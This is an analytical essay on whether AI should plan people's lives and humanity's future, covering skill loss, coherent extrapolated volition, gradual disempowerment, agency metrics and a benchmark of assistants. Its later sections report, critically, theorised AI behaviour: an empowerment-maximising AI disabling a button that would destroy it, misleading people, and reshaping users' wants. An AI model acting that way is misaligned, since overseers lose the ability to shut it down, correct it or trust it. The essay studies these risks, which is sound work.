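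Planning also differs from square roots because people often find out what they want by doing it. When Ana works out how many flights home she could afford, she may discover that two visits a year would make her miserable. If she lost the habit of planning, she could still get whatever she aimed at, but her aims might be less well considered, and the loss would then affect her autonomy as well as her convenience. So the argument from square roots works well for route-finding and arithmetic, but less well for planning that helps a person settle her aims.

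Another defence of following plans is that it frees attention for choices people care about more. Denton and colleagues allow that handing over routine work could, in principle, free people for more creative and strategic work. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, accept that using a tool to reduce mental effort can help learning when it leaves more room for reflection. Ana could let the AI compare rents and spend the evening talking to her parents about the move. But the plan in version 2 settles the large questions as well as the small ones, so fewer of the choices she cares about are left for her to make.

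AI help does not always weaken people's skills. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. Bastani and colleagues' trial provides firmer evidence because the researchers decided which tutor each pupil got. Liu and colleagues report that the protective version of the tutor partly prevented the harm. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, AI mentoring that withheld answers and asked about strategy appeared to support students' ability to manage their own learning. An assistant that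 asks Ana questions before it proposes anything might similarly support her ability to make her own plans.

Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output although only one of them has become more skilled, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and linked them to the entry lists of contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and screened out those who used it in place of practice, though this evidence is observational. Similarly, two people could make equally sensible life plans with AI although only one of them has become better at planning.

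### From fractions to careers

Fractions, mazes and colonoscopies all have right answers, and people can repeat them many times. A person chooses a career only a few times, may wait years to learn how it turned out, and never sees how the alternatives would have turned out. The experiments therefore suggest only that if Ana accepts a finished plan, she will probably understand her options less well than if she had compared them herself, and find it harder to change course without help. They give little reason to think that accepting one plan would make her worse at planning in general.

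Accepting AI plans for everything might weaken people's ability to make their own. Nobody gets much practice at choosing careers, so people presumably prepare for large decisions by making smaller ones, such as how to spend a summer or whether to leave a bad flatshare. If that practice carries over, an assistant that makes only small decisions for a twenty-year-old could harm their judgement more than one that makes a single large decision for a fifty-year-old. If it doesn't carry over, delegating small decisions does very little harm.

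Records of how people use AI can't settle this question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such records capture the use of existing abilities much better than the formation of new ones, while the controlled studies that can measure learning don't reach the scale at which people use AI. A suitable trial would have to last about three years and recruit both people starting adult life and people in their forties, to distinguish failing to develop an ability from losing it. Researchers would randomly assign people in each age group to an assistant that supplied finished plans, one that helped only with plans the person had begun, or one that only looked up facts. If 30% dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 570 people for each of the six groups, or about 3,400 in total, to end with 400 per group, as in the evening-course trial.

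At the end, everyone would spend a month without the assistant and plan something that mattered to them, such as a change of job or a move. Judges who didn't know which assistant each person had used would rate how well the plan fitted the person's written aims, whether the person had considered serious alternatives, and how they had prepared for likely setbacks. Participants would also look for mistakes planted in an AI's plan, to test whether they could still supervise an AI.

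The researchers should repeat the tests six months later, after everyone has gone back to planning without help. If the people who had received finished plans caught up by then, Ana could rely on her AI for years and recover her judgement when she needed it. If the younger ones stayed behind, handing over decisions at twenty would be hard to reverse at thirty, and even someone who cared only about results would have a reason to make some decisions themselves early in life, even if those decisions were worse.

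## Who decides humanity's direction if AI plans it

If Ana's AI serves her badly, she can switch to another assistant or turn to friends who still make their own plans. Humanity has nobody outside itself to turn to, so a mistake by an AI that planned for everyone could last far longer than Ana's regret about a job.

### An AI that works out what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who gave him box A would be following his instructions but wouldn't get him the diamond.

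Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where these wishes agree. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a confused preference held by 60%.

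Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious when it could not predict people's future wishes, when those wishes were contradictory, or when they were too remote for people today to understand. It should then be much more willing to prevent something people would regret than to push them towards something new. Where humanity's course depends on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. This partly addresses Ruth Chang's concern, because the AI would not make people's commitments for them.

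Yudkowsky meant the scheme only as a starting point. The AI's first task would be to work out what humanity would like to put in its place, which might be another AI, a constitution or no AI at all. He was still changing his mind as he wrote, and warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

### Whether the plan would be humanity's own

One of Yudkowsky's aims is to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He thinks his scheme does this because everything the AI aims at comes from human minds, so people never hand themselves over to an "external god". People's present decisions would also carry some weight from the start, and more as people grew wiser, until direct votes could settle matters.

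Before that point, the AI could overrule a vote if it predicted that people's future selves would be horrified by the result. It would also judge whether people had become wise enough, so requiring it to step aside once they had would not limit its power much.

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's early readers, objected that the AI would be an alien gift that fixed what humanity could not fix for itself. He replied that it would give people a breathing space to grow up. He added that its programmers and their donors were human and intended the help, so humanity would be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". This second argument is weak, because Ana's assistant also had well-meaning human makers and nobody would conclude that Ana planned her own move.

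People would have little opportunity to argue with the AI. Yudkowsky guessed that debating with people or showing them its reasoning would harm them, because they might stop developing their own philosophies and ask it for answers instead. Its silence may protect their thinking, but it also prevents them from checking the reasoning behind the rules they live under.

The AI's programmers would have more say, at least early on. Yudkowsky writes that they would be forbidden to adjust a running AI to get results they liked, but they could shut it down or appoint a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Eventually they would set the AI irrevocably in motion and give up their special role. After that, the rules would change if people objected to them, or if the AI predicted that people would object later.

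This is close to version 3 of Ana's story, with the whole species in her place. If humanity had different values, it would get a different future, so someone who measures control by dependence could say that people are still in control. A defender of authorship would answer that people didn't do the thinking, because the AI calculates where their debates would have led without those debates ever taking place.

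### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think people should hold those debates. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending centuries on such reflection before people settle other stars or fix their values for good, though he doubts that anything quite like it will happen.

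If an AI could perfectly predict the result of a thousand-year reflection, both proposals would lead to the same future, and Yudkowsky's would get there a thousand years sooner. Anyone who still preferred the reflection would have to value reflecting itself, just as someone who refuses Nozick's result machine has to value acting. If the prediction might be wrong, the reflection also has a practical advantage, because people who reach a monstrous conclusion can notice it and go on arguing. But propaganda or war can ruin a real debate, while Yudkowsky's AI could disregard influences that people would not want to count.

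A reflection lasting centuries would also have an unusual kind of authorship, because the people who finished it might hold values that would have appalled those who began it, who would be long dead. Somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting early, since one group with a powerful enough AI could settle the matter for everyone. Whoever could stop them would already control much of humanity's direction. MacAskill recognises the related paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

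### How control could fade without anyone choosing it

Yudkowsky, Ord and MacAskill all imagine somebody deliberately setting up a process for humanity to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if nobody chose that result and no AI tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people openly steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and deciding what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than deliberate steering does. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

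People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so businesses have a reason to make those things. Pay for work has accounted for about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose out to firms that replace them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People with less to spend have less influence over what the economy produces. They might live comfortably on investments or state payments even as a growing share of economic activity served purposes unrelated to theirs.

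Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. Human culture might still flourish on a smaller scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

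Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a ruler who provokes too many people risks a revolt. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would have much less to fear. It might still hold elections, but it would risk less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they hardly need to tax them.

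Losses in one of these areas make it harder to repair the others. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, just as it needs them less and less. If they asked it to protect them from manipulative AI content, they would give it more power over what they read and believe. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on lobbying against limits on AI. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

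### Objections to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this account together with a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It observes that such scenarios share an assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI will improve without interruption while people lose power.

The assumption looks more doubtful in Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers a collapse. AI development needs chip factories, reliable electricity and confident investors, so such damage might stop it before people had lost much power. This is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because the economy they describe could grow fast and look healthy throughout. A slump or a war would delay the process, but firms would have the same reasons to replace people afterward.

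Norway weakens the comparison with oil states, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in many countries do no paid work and live partly on state pensions, yet politicians court them because they vote. Laws and habits can evidently protect people even after the need that helped create those protections has shrunk. But pensioners have the support of younger voters who expect to retire, and Norway still relies on human workers, soldiers and officials. No state has yet replaced all these people with machines, so neither example shows what would happen if one did.

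Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They argue that pressure in one area spills into the others, so companies that gain from AI would also try to influence the governments and public opinion that people would need to stop it. They also expect anyone who resists replacing people to lose out to those who don't. That competition is a real threat to armies and export industries, which face rivals, but much less of one to a family court or a village school, which no foreign competitor can drive out of business.

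In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) accepts the idea of a gradual loss but assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests. Such an AI would in effect place the whole species under conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. Like Ana, people could then insist on making their own decisions and get worse results, or they could submit.

Krook holds that no reward could make up for the lost autonomy, and compares people living under such an AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery claimed to see. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The comparison doesn't settle the argument, because it depends on the slaves' misery and on their owners' exploitation of them. Someone who believes Ana loses nothing by following a better plan is thinking of people who really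 are well off, under an AI that doesn't exploit them.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

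One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. The possible results it lists are that people feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". Experts rated only risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in this one.

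Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause within five years. Assuming that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five. Loss of agency was not one of the five, so its average lay between 5% and 10%. Assuming no new effort, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 risks. In that scenario, the five most severe risks had average severity scores of 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, and loss of agency was not among them.

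The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and their comments suggest that they were not all considering the same dangers. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new efforts and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and values becoming locked in. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm, the level below catastrophe, and cited suicides linked to people's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A third feared that societies would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off. The average therefore combines dangers to particular people with dangers to humanity's control of its future.

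The scale was also poorly suited to this risk. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy, and the scale's ten kinds of harm did not include loss of agency itself. If AI ran a peaceful and prosperous world that people could no longer redirect, one expert could have rated the harm as slight, while another could have counted it as permanent authoritarian rule and rated it as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues caution that the scale may suit sudden disasters better than slow social change, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. A five-year forecast is also of little use for judging a process that could take decades.

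### Whether humanity has ever steered

People can lose control of humanity's direction only if they have some now, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. For example, people have warmed the climate without anyone setting out to. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrains the largest-scale outcomes, even if everyone is free to act otherwise for a time. They also quote MacInnes and co-authors, who wrote in a 2024 paper that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

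Suppose two countries can each develop a dangerous technology quickly or slowly. If both go slowly, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1. Now suppose that racing together is worth 5 to each instead. They still race. The outcome is the same whether both would prefer to go slowly or both would prefer to race, so it does not depend on their shared preference.

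An AI that both countries trusted to monitor and enforce an agreement could change this. They would go slowly in the first case and race in the second, so what they did together would then depend on what they both wanted. If they had also written the agreement, they would have authored more of their common future than they could have without the AI.

This argument has some force, but it exaggerates how helpless people are. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and health workers from rival countries eradicated smallpox. People already have a limited ability to steer humanity's direction, which an AI would add to but could also weaken.

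A shared aim may not exist, either. Suppose three equal groups rank three possible futures. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever future the AI chose, a majority would prefer one particular alternative. The AI would need a rule for combining people's preferences, and whoever wrote that rule would in effect decide the result. Yudkowsky's AI would probably hold back in such a case because people's wishes would conflict, and the decision would return to the rivals.

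Humanity could be disempowered even if it never chose its own direction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions served people largely because the institutions needed them. They do not claim that people ever directed history together, and people can lose this leverage even if they never used it to carry out a plan. A ship's crew who have never agreed on a destination can still refuse to row. If people gave up such leverage to an AI that enforced their agreements, and could not dismiss it, they would be in much the same position as the slave of Pettit's kind master.

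### Drafting a plan and revising it

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define humanity as permanently disempowered when it has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people remained alive and prosperous. They distinguish it from delegating decisions to AI, because people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the AI, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. If so, permanently losing the power to revise a plan may matter much more than who drafts it.

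Japan's constitution gives this proposal some support. American occupation officials wrote the first draft in about a week in 1946, and the Japanese parliament debated and altered it. The final text allowed later parliaments and voters to amend it, but they left it unchanged for more than seventy-five years. Few people would say that Japan lost control of its direction because foreigners wrote the draft. Yet the power to amend the constitution did not satisfy everybody, and some Japanese politicians have campaigned for a new one because of its foreign origin.

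Time is another reason to care more about revising plans than about drafting them. People who let an AI draft their plans for ten years may be able to start drafting again afterward, but if they permanently lose the power to revise those plans, everyone born later loses it too. Even a 1% chance of this each decade would compound to about 63% over a thousand years.

People can formally have this power and be unable to use it. To change course, they have to notice that something is wrong, think of an alternative, agree on it and get it carried out. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people might manage the first three steps but not the last, because the institutions would no longer need them. If AI had done all the planning for generations, people might also be unable to think of an alternative. They could then reject a plan but would have to ask the AI for another, which would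 leave them with little more than Ana's veto in version 2. Revising a plan involves some drafting, so people have to practise drafting if they want to keep the power to revise.

People might also keep the power but never want to use it, because AI had shaped what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Widespread approval would be weak evidence that this had not happened, because in a study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

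An unlimited power to revise would include the power to abolish itself, so anyone who wants that power to last has to make at least one rule that later generations can't change. It is hard to say how many other rules should be permanent. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes might include a bill of rights that bound people forever, even if they changed their minds. But he also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If they had been able to bind their descendants on that subject, they would have been confident that they were protecting something good.

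Each side would value the power to revise the plan for a different reason. A supporter of better plans wants it to guard against an AI's mistakes, and could give it up once mistakes were rare enough. A defender of control wants it even if the AI makes no mistakes, because without it the future would not depend on what people chose. A defender of authorship considers it necessary but not enough. People might approve every plan an AI offered for ten thousand years, perhaps as happily as the inhabitants of Bostrom's solved world, while remaining free to refuse each one. They would have avoided permanent disempowerment, but the ideas for nearly everything they did would have come from the AI.

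### What would tell the views apart

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but not whether institutions had stopped serving them. To find that out, researchers could compare governments that draw a growing share of their revenue from AI with similar governments that still rely on taxing wages, and count how often policies with majority support become law in each. If governments responded less to voters as they came to depend less on taxing their wages, that would support the theory. If they responded as before, laws and democratic habits would be protecting people better than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

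People could test their power to revise an AI's plans by using it. If an AI planned a city's bus network, residents could vote once a year for a change that the AI advises against. Researchers could then record how long the change took, how much it cost, and whether anyone could design the new routes without AI. If the time and cost rose steadily over ten years while residents stayed content with their buses, the city would be losing its power to revise the plan, and satisfaction surveys could not detect the loss.

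An experiment could also test whether AI gives groups more control over their joint outcomes. Researchers would give groups of players a conflict like the one between the two countries, randomly assign which outcome the players preferred, and let half the groups use an AI that proposed and enforced agreements. The AI would have increased the players' collective control if results followed their preferences more closely with it than without it. If results stayed close to the AI's first proposal whatever the players preferred, the AI would be determining the outcome.

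None of these tests can settle whether drafting matters for its own sake. Two civilisations could have equally good futures and the same practical power to change them, even if one argued its way to its plan over several centuries and the other accepted an AI's plan in an afternoon and never wished to alter it. Anyone who thinks only the power to revise matters has to say that the second lost nothing by letting an AI draft its plan.

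## How an AI could help without deciding first

An AI can help people plan without doing the planning for them. For example, it could improve the conditions under which they choose, as Yudkowsky suggests in *Free to Optimize*. He takes the idea from law, where courts follow earlier rulings even when a judge could decide the current case better by departing from them. This makes the law predictable, so people can sign contracts and make plans knowing what will follow.

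A powerful AI could likewise give people "a world that works on improved rules" and then leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to use. Yudkowsky compares them to gravity, which doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, so engineers learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly. If an AI might make exceptions, people would be tempted to plead with it instead. In Ana's case, an improved rule might let anyone who takes a job abroad return to their old one within a year. Moving would be less risky, but she would still choose where to live.

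Good rules of this kind may be hard to find. Yudkowsky admits that modern law fails his test, since no one can know all the regulations, let alone plan around them. A reader of the essay objected in a comment that the improvements people want may be too complicated to work like gravity. Applying them might take intelligence, and people would then still be living under another mind's control.

An AI that chooses rules can also be choosing results. If it could forecast what Ana would do under every possible rule, it could pick one that would lead her to decide to leave. To prevent this, it would have to choose rules without using forecasts about particular people. It would then have to let some people ruin themselves under rules that suited almost everyone else.

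### Agency as a separate goal

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can take away people's choices while doing exactly what they intend. An AI that aims to satisfy intentions can succeed by meeting them, or by shifting them towards things that are easier to provide. If Ana's assistant recommends quiet towns for years and she comes to want them, it will satisfy her more often without getting any better at helping her. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

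Mitelut and colleagues therefore want the AI to calculate a separate score for agency, add it to the score for satisfying intentions, and choose the action with the highest total. They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. The AI lists the goals open to a person that would be good for her, and gives each a value f that reflects both its worth and her ability to achieve it. Her agency is the sum:

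F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Before acting, the AI estimates what each goal would be worth afterwards. It counts goals that keep or gain value in full, and multiplies the value of those that lose value by a penalty weight. The full version of the calculation adds up the results for everyone affected.

The weight is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from making up for the loss of another, but it doesn't. Suppose Ana has two goals worth 10 each, and an action would raise one to 25 and destroy the other. The destroyed goal counts as 0 whatever its weight, so her total rises from 20 to 25 and the AI goes ahead. Applying the weight to the amount lost would work better. If losses counted double, the action would bring a gain of 15 and a weighted loss of 20, and the AI would reject it.

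Mitelut and colleagues simulate a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. The value she places on each option drifts at random, but without an AI she keeps choosing all four about equally often. They add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to her. This effect is 1/200 as large as the random influences, yet one option ends up dominating.

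Even a small nudge can matter if it is repeated in the same direction. Ten thousand random pushes of equal size, up or down, mostly cancel out and typically leave an option's value about 100 pushes from where it started. Ten thousand nudges in one direction, each 1/200 of a push, add up to 50 pushes. When Mitelut and colleagues let the AI see only a person's original values, the person's choices narrowed less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift an option's value preserved the choices better.

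The narrowing follows from the assumption that recommending an option makes people value it more. Real people also get bored, or distrust advice that never changes. The simulated person earned more with the AI than without it, so someone who favors better plans could call the result a success. Still, the simulations show that an AI can change what someone wants without bad intentions or much influence at any one moment.

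Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that an AI pre-empts human agency once it predicts people's choices accurately enough, and give accuracy above 30% as an example. They cite studies in which researchers used brain scans to predict simple choices, such as which hand would press a button, better than chance several seconds beforehand. But 30% is a strange threshold, since a coin toss predicts a yes-or-no decision half the time. And predicting that Ana will take the job doesn't decide anything until the AI accepts it for her. The claim is more convincing as a warning about incentives, because scoring an AI on how well it satisfies people gives it a reason to make them predictable.

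### Measuring what a person can change

Other researchers want AI to preserve a person's influence over outcomes, which they measure as empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum information that her actions can carry about the later state of the world, across all the ways she could choose among them. This information is the amount by which learning what she did reduces uncertainty about that state.

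| What Ana's choice can do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Reliably bring about any one of four distinguishable outcomes | 2 bits |
| Reliably settle whether she goes or stays | 1 bit |
| Settle whether she goes or stays, with a 10% chance of the opposite happening | 0.53 bits |
| Nothing, because the outcome is fixed in advance | 0 bits |

In version 4, Ana has no empowerment over which country she lives in. If she can go or stay in both versions 1 and 2, she has as much empowerment in version 2 as in version 1, even though the AI wrote the whole plan in version 2. Empowerment therefore measures control but not authorship.

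Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train a coding assistant. They cut human-written programs at random points and had a language model estimate the likelihood of the code that followed. They trained the assistant to write the longest stretch of that code whose combined likelihood stayed above a chosen threshold, and to stop there. If each small piece of code were 95% predictable and the threshold were 50%, the assistant would write 13 pieces. The assistant does the routine typing, and the programmer takes over at the next decision.

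In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

The method leaves the person to decide whatever is hard to predict, which works well for code but less well for Ana. Her assistant in version 3 can predict that she will take the job, so under this method it should treat her acceptance as routine and write the letter. The better an AI knows someone, the fewer decisions the method leaves to that person, even when the decisions are important.

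Empowering one person can disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's influence while a bystander pursued her own goals. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. Similarly, Ana's assistant could reserve every viewing of the best flats and leave other tenants with nothing to choose from. In the simulations, a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, so the goal developers set matters as well as the AI's power.

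### Protecting goals a person might turn out to have

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposes a standard called non-obstruction. An AI meets it if switching the AI on leaves people at least as able to achieve each goal in a given set as they would have been without it. The set includes goals people might have as well as their actual goals.

Suppose that without an AI, Ana would have a 60% chance of a good life abroad if she wanted one, and a 90% chance of a good life at home if she wanted that. An AI that raised her chance abroad to 95% and didn't change her chance at home would pass. An AI that raised her chance abroad to 99% but cut her chance at home to 20% would fail, even if she wanted to go abroad. The AI in version 4 fails for the same reason.

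An AI that does nothing also meets this standard, so the standard can rule out harm without ensuring help. It also gets easier to meet as people come to depend on AI. After 20 years of relying on her assistant, Ana might manage so badly without it that almost any way it treated her would count as an improvement.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further, proposing an AI whose whole purpose is to increase people's power. The AI considers every goal a person might have, without trying to learn what she wants. It estimates her chance of achieving each goal if she tried, squares the chances and adds them up. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of the total, so four goals she could achieve for certain give 2 bits.

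In a small test, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the measure from a list of principles and works out how such an AI would behave. With suitable settings, no gain to one other person who already has a choice could justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. The AI would commit to responding to instructions in known ways, because people can plan better when they can predict what it will do. It would also ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the paper's formula implies that one confirmation raises their chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%, after a small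 discount for delay. A second confirmation would lower it slightly.

The AI would also limit how many options it offers, because people choose badly from long lists, but the limit is generous. If someone picks the flat she wants 88% of the time when choosing between two, then by the formula the AI would offer her about six, even though she would then pick the one she wants only about 60% of the time.

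Squaring the chances would also give the AI a reason to replace luck with a result Ana didn't choose. If she were equally likely to end up in any of four cities whatever she did, her score would be −2 bits. If the AI made sure she ended up in one particular city, her score would rise to 0, even though she controls nothing in either case.

Heitzig and Potham point out some dangers themselves. Their AI would usually let people pause it, but it would often disable a button that destroyed it, because losing its help for good would reduce their power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. An AI that misleads people and stops them from getting rid of it protects their agency poorly, even if its calculations are correct. The behaviour in the 2026 paper comes from theory, so researchers don't yet know whether a system working among real people would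 act this way.

### Asking before answering

Koralus proposes an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject, but doesn't try to persuade the student of a particular answer. They may still disagree at the end. Koralus thinks a judgement is a person's own if it would survive the further questions she ought to consider, no matter who thought of them.

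Koralus gives the example of a hungry person in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables. If the delivery app shows them what is most popular nearby, they may order that for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they thought about it. An AI built on Koralus's plan would remind them of what they care about. It could ask Ana how often she needs to see her parents and what would make her regret staying. Koralus also wants users to own their assistants and keep their conversations private, since people can't think freely if a company or government might be watching.

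Koralus concedes that questions can manipulate, and that endless questions lead to paralysis. An assistant that asked Ana only about her parents' health would steer her home without recommending anything. Yang's experiment with the investment letter provides some evidence of paralysis, since people whose assistant questioned them or asked to comment were less likely to send anything.

Koralus doesn't test his design, but an experiment could check whether it steers people. Researchers could recruit people with a real decision to make and secretly assign the AI a random option to favour while it asked them questions. If people's final decisions tended to match that option, the questions would be acting as hidden advice. A comparison group without the AI would show whether the questions also stopped people from deciding.

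### What assistants do when users ask them to decide

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 25 language models supported their users' agency. For each of six kinds of behaviour, a model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model marked every reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
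|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values, such as a love of palindromes that costs money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim that the user didn't ask about | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
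| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |

To check the marking, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The model's marks agreed moderately well with their average rating, and better than individual raters' scores agreed with one another.

In the test on important decisions, the user asks the AI to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Within OpenAI, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Typically, the model hesitated but still recommended a course of action.

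No company did well at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on accepting unusual values. The scores cover only single exchanges with models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to agents that now work for a user all day.

A high score on important decisions may also not always be good. An assistant that recommended the move in version 1, after Ana asked for its opinion, would probably lose points, but even people who think she should author her own life need not object to the recommendation. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer low-scoring assistants, and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

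Companies' written rules for their models come closer to version 1. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to point out when a request seemed to conflict with a user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Neither rule requires a model to withhold its opinion. But both companies wrote their rules largely with conversations in mind, where nothing happens until the user acts, and an agent with access to Ana's email could act before she does.

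### When people would rather not choose

Protecting people's agency can itself be paternalistic. If Ana is exhausted and asks an AI to choose a flat for her, and it makes her compare six instead, it is practising what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism.

The objection works against an assistant that refuses to decide. It is weaker against one that asks Ana once which subjects she wants to leave to it, and then does as she says. Answering takes her a few minutes and is itself a decision about how to live. The objection also has little force against protecting her ability to change her mind, since she can delegate everything today and still want to cancel next year.

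Anthropic's standard, that people should rely on AI in ways they would endorse on reflection, seems a sensible compromise, but someone has to judge what they would endorse. If Claude predicts how much reliance Ana would endorse and acts on that prediction, it has decided for her how much to delegate. It could ask her instead, at least about careers and homes, but asking about every small matter would bring back the burden she wanted to escape.

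### Which choices count

An AI that protects choices needs a way to tell which ones matter, and any way of doing this favours some views of a good life over others. Counting outcomes has the same problem. Choosing among sixteen brands of toothpaste gives Ana 4 bits of empowerment, while choosing whether to emigrate gives her 1. An AI that maximised total empowerment could take away her choice of country to give her more brands to choose from.

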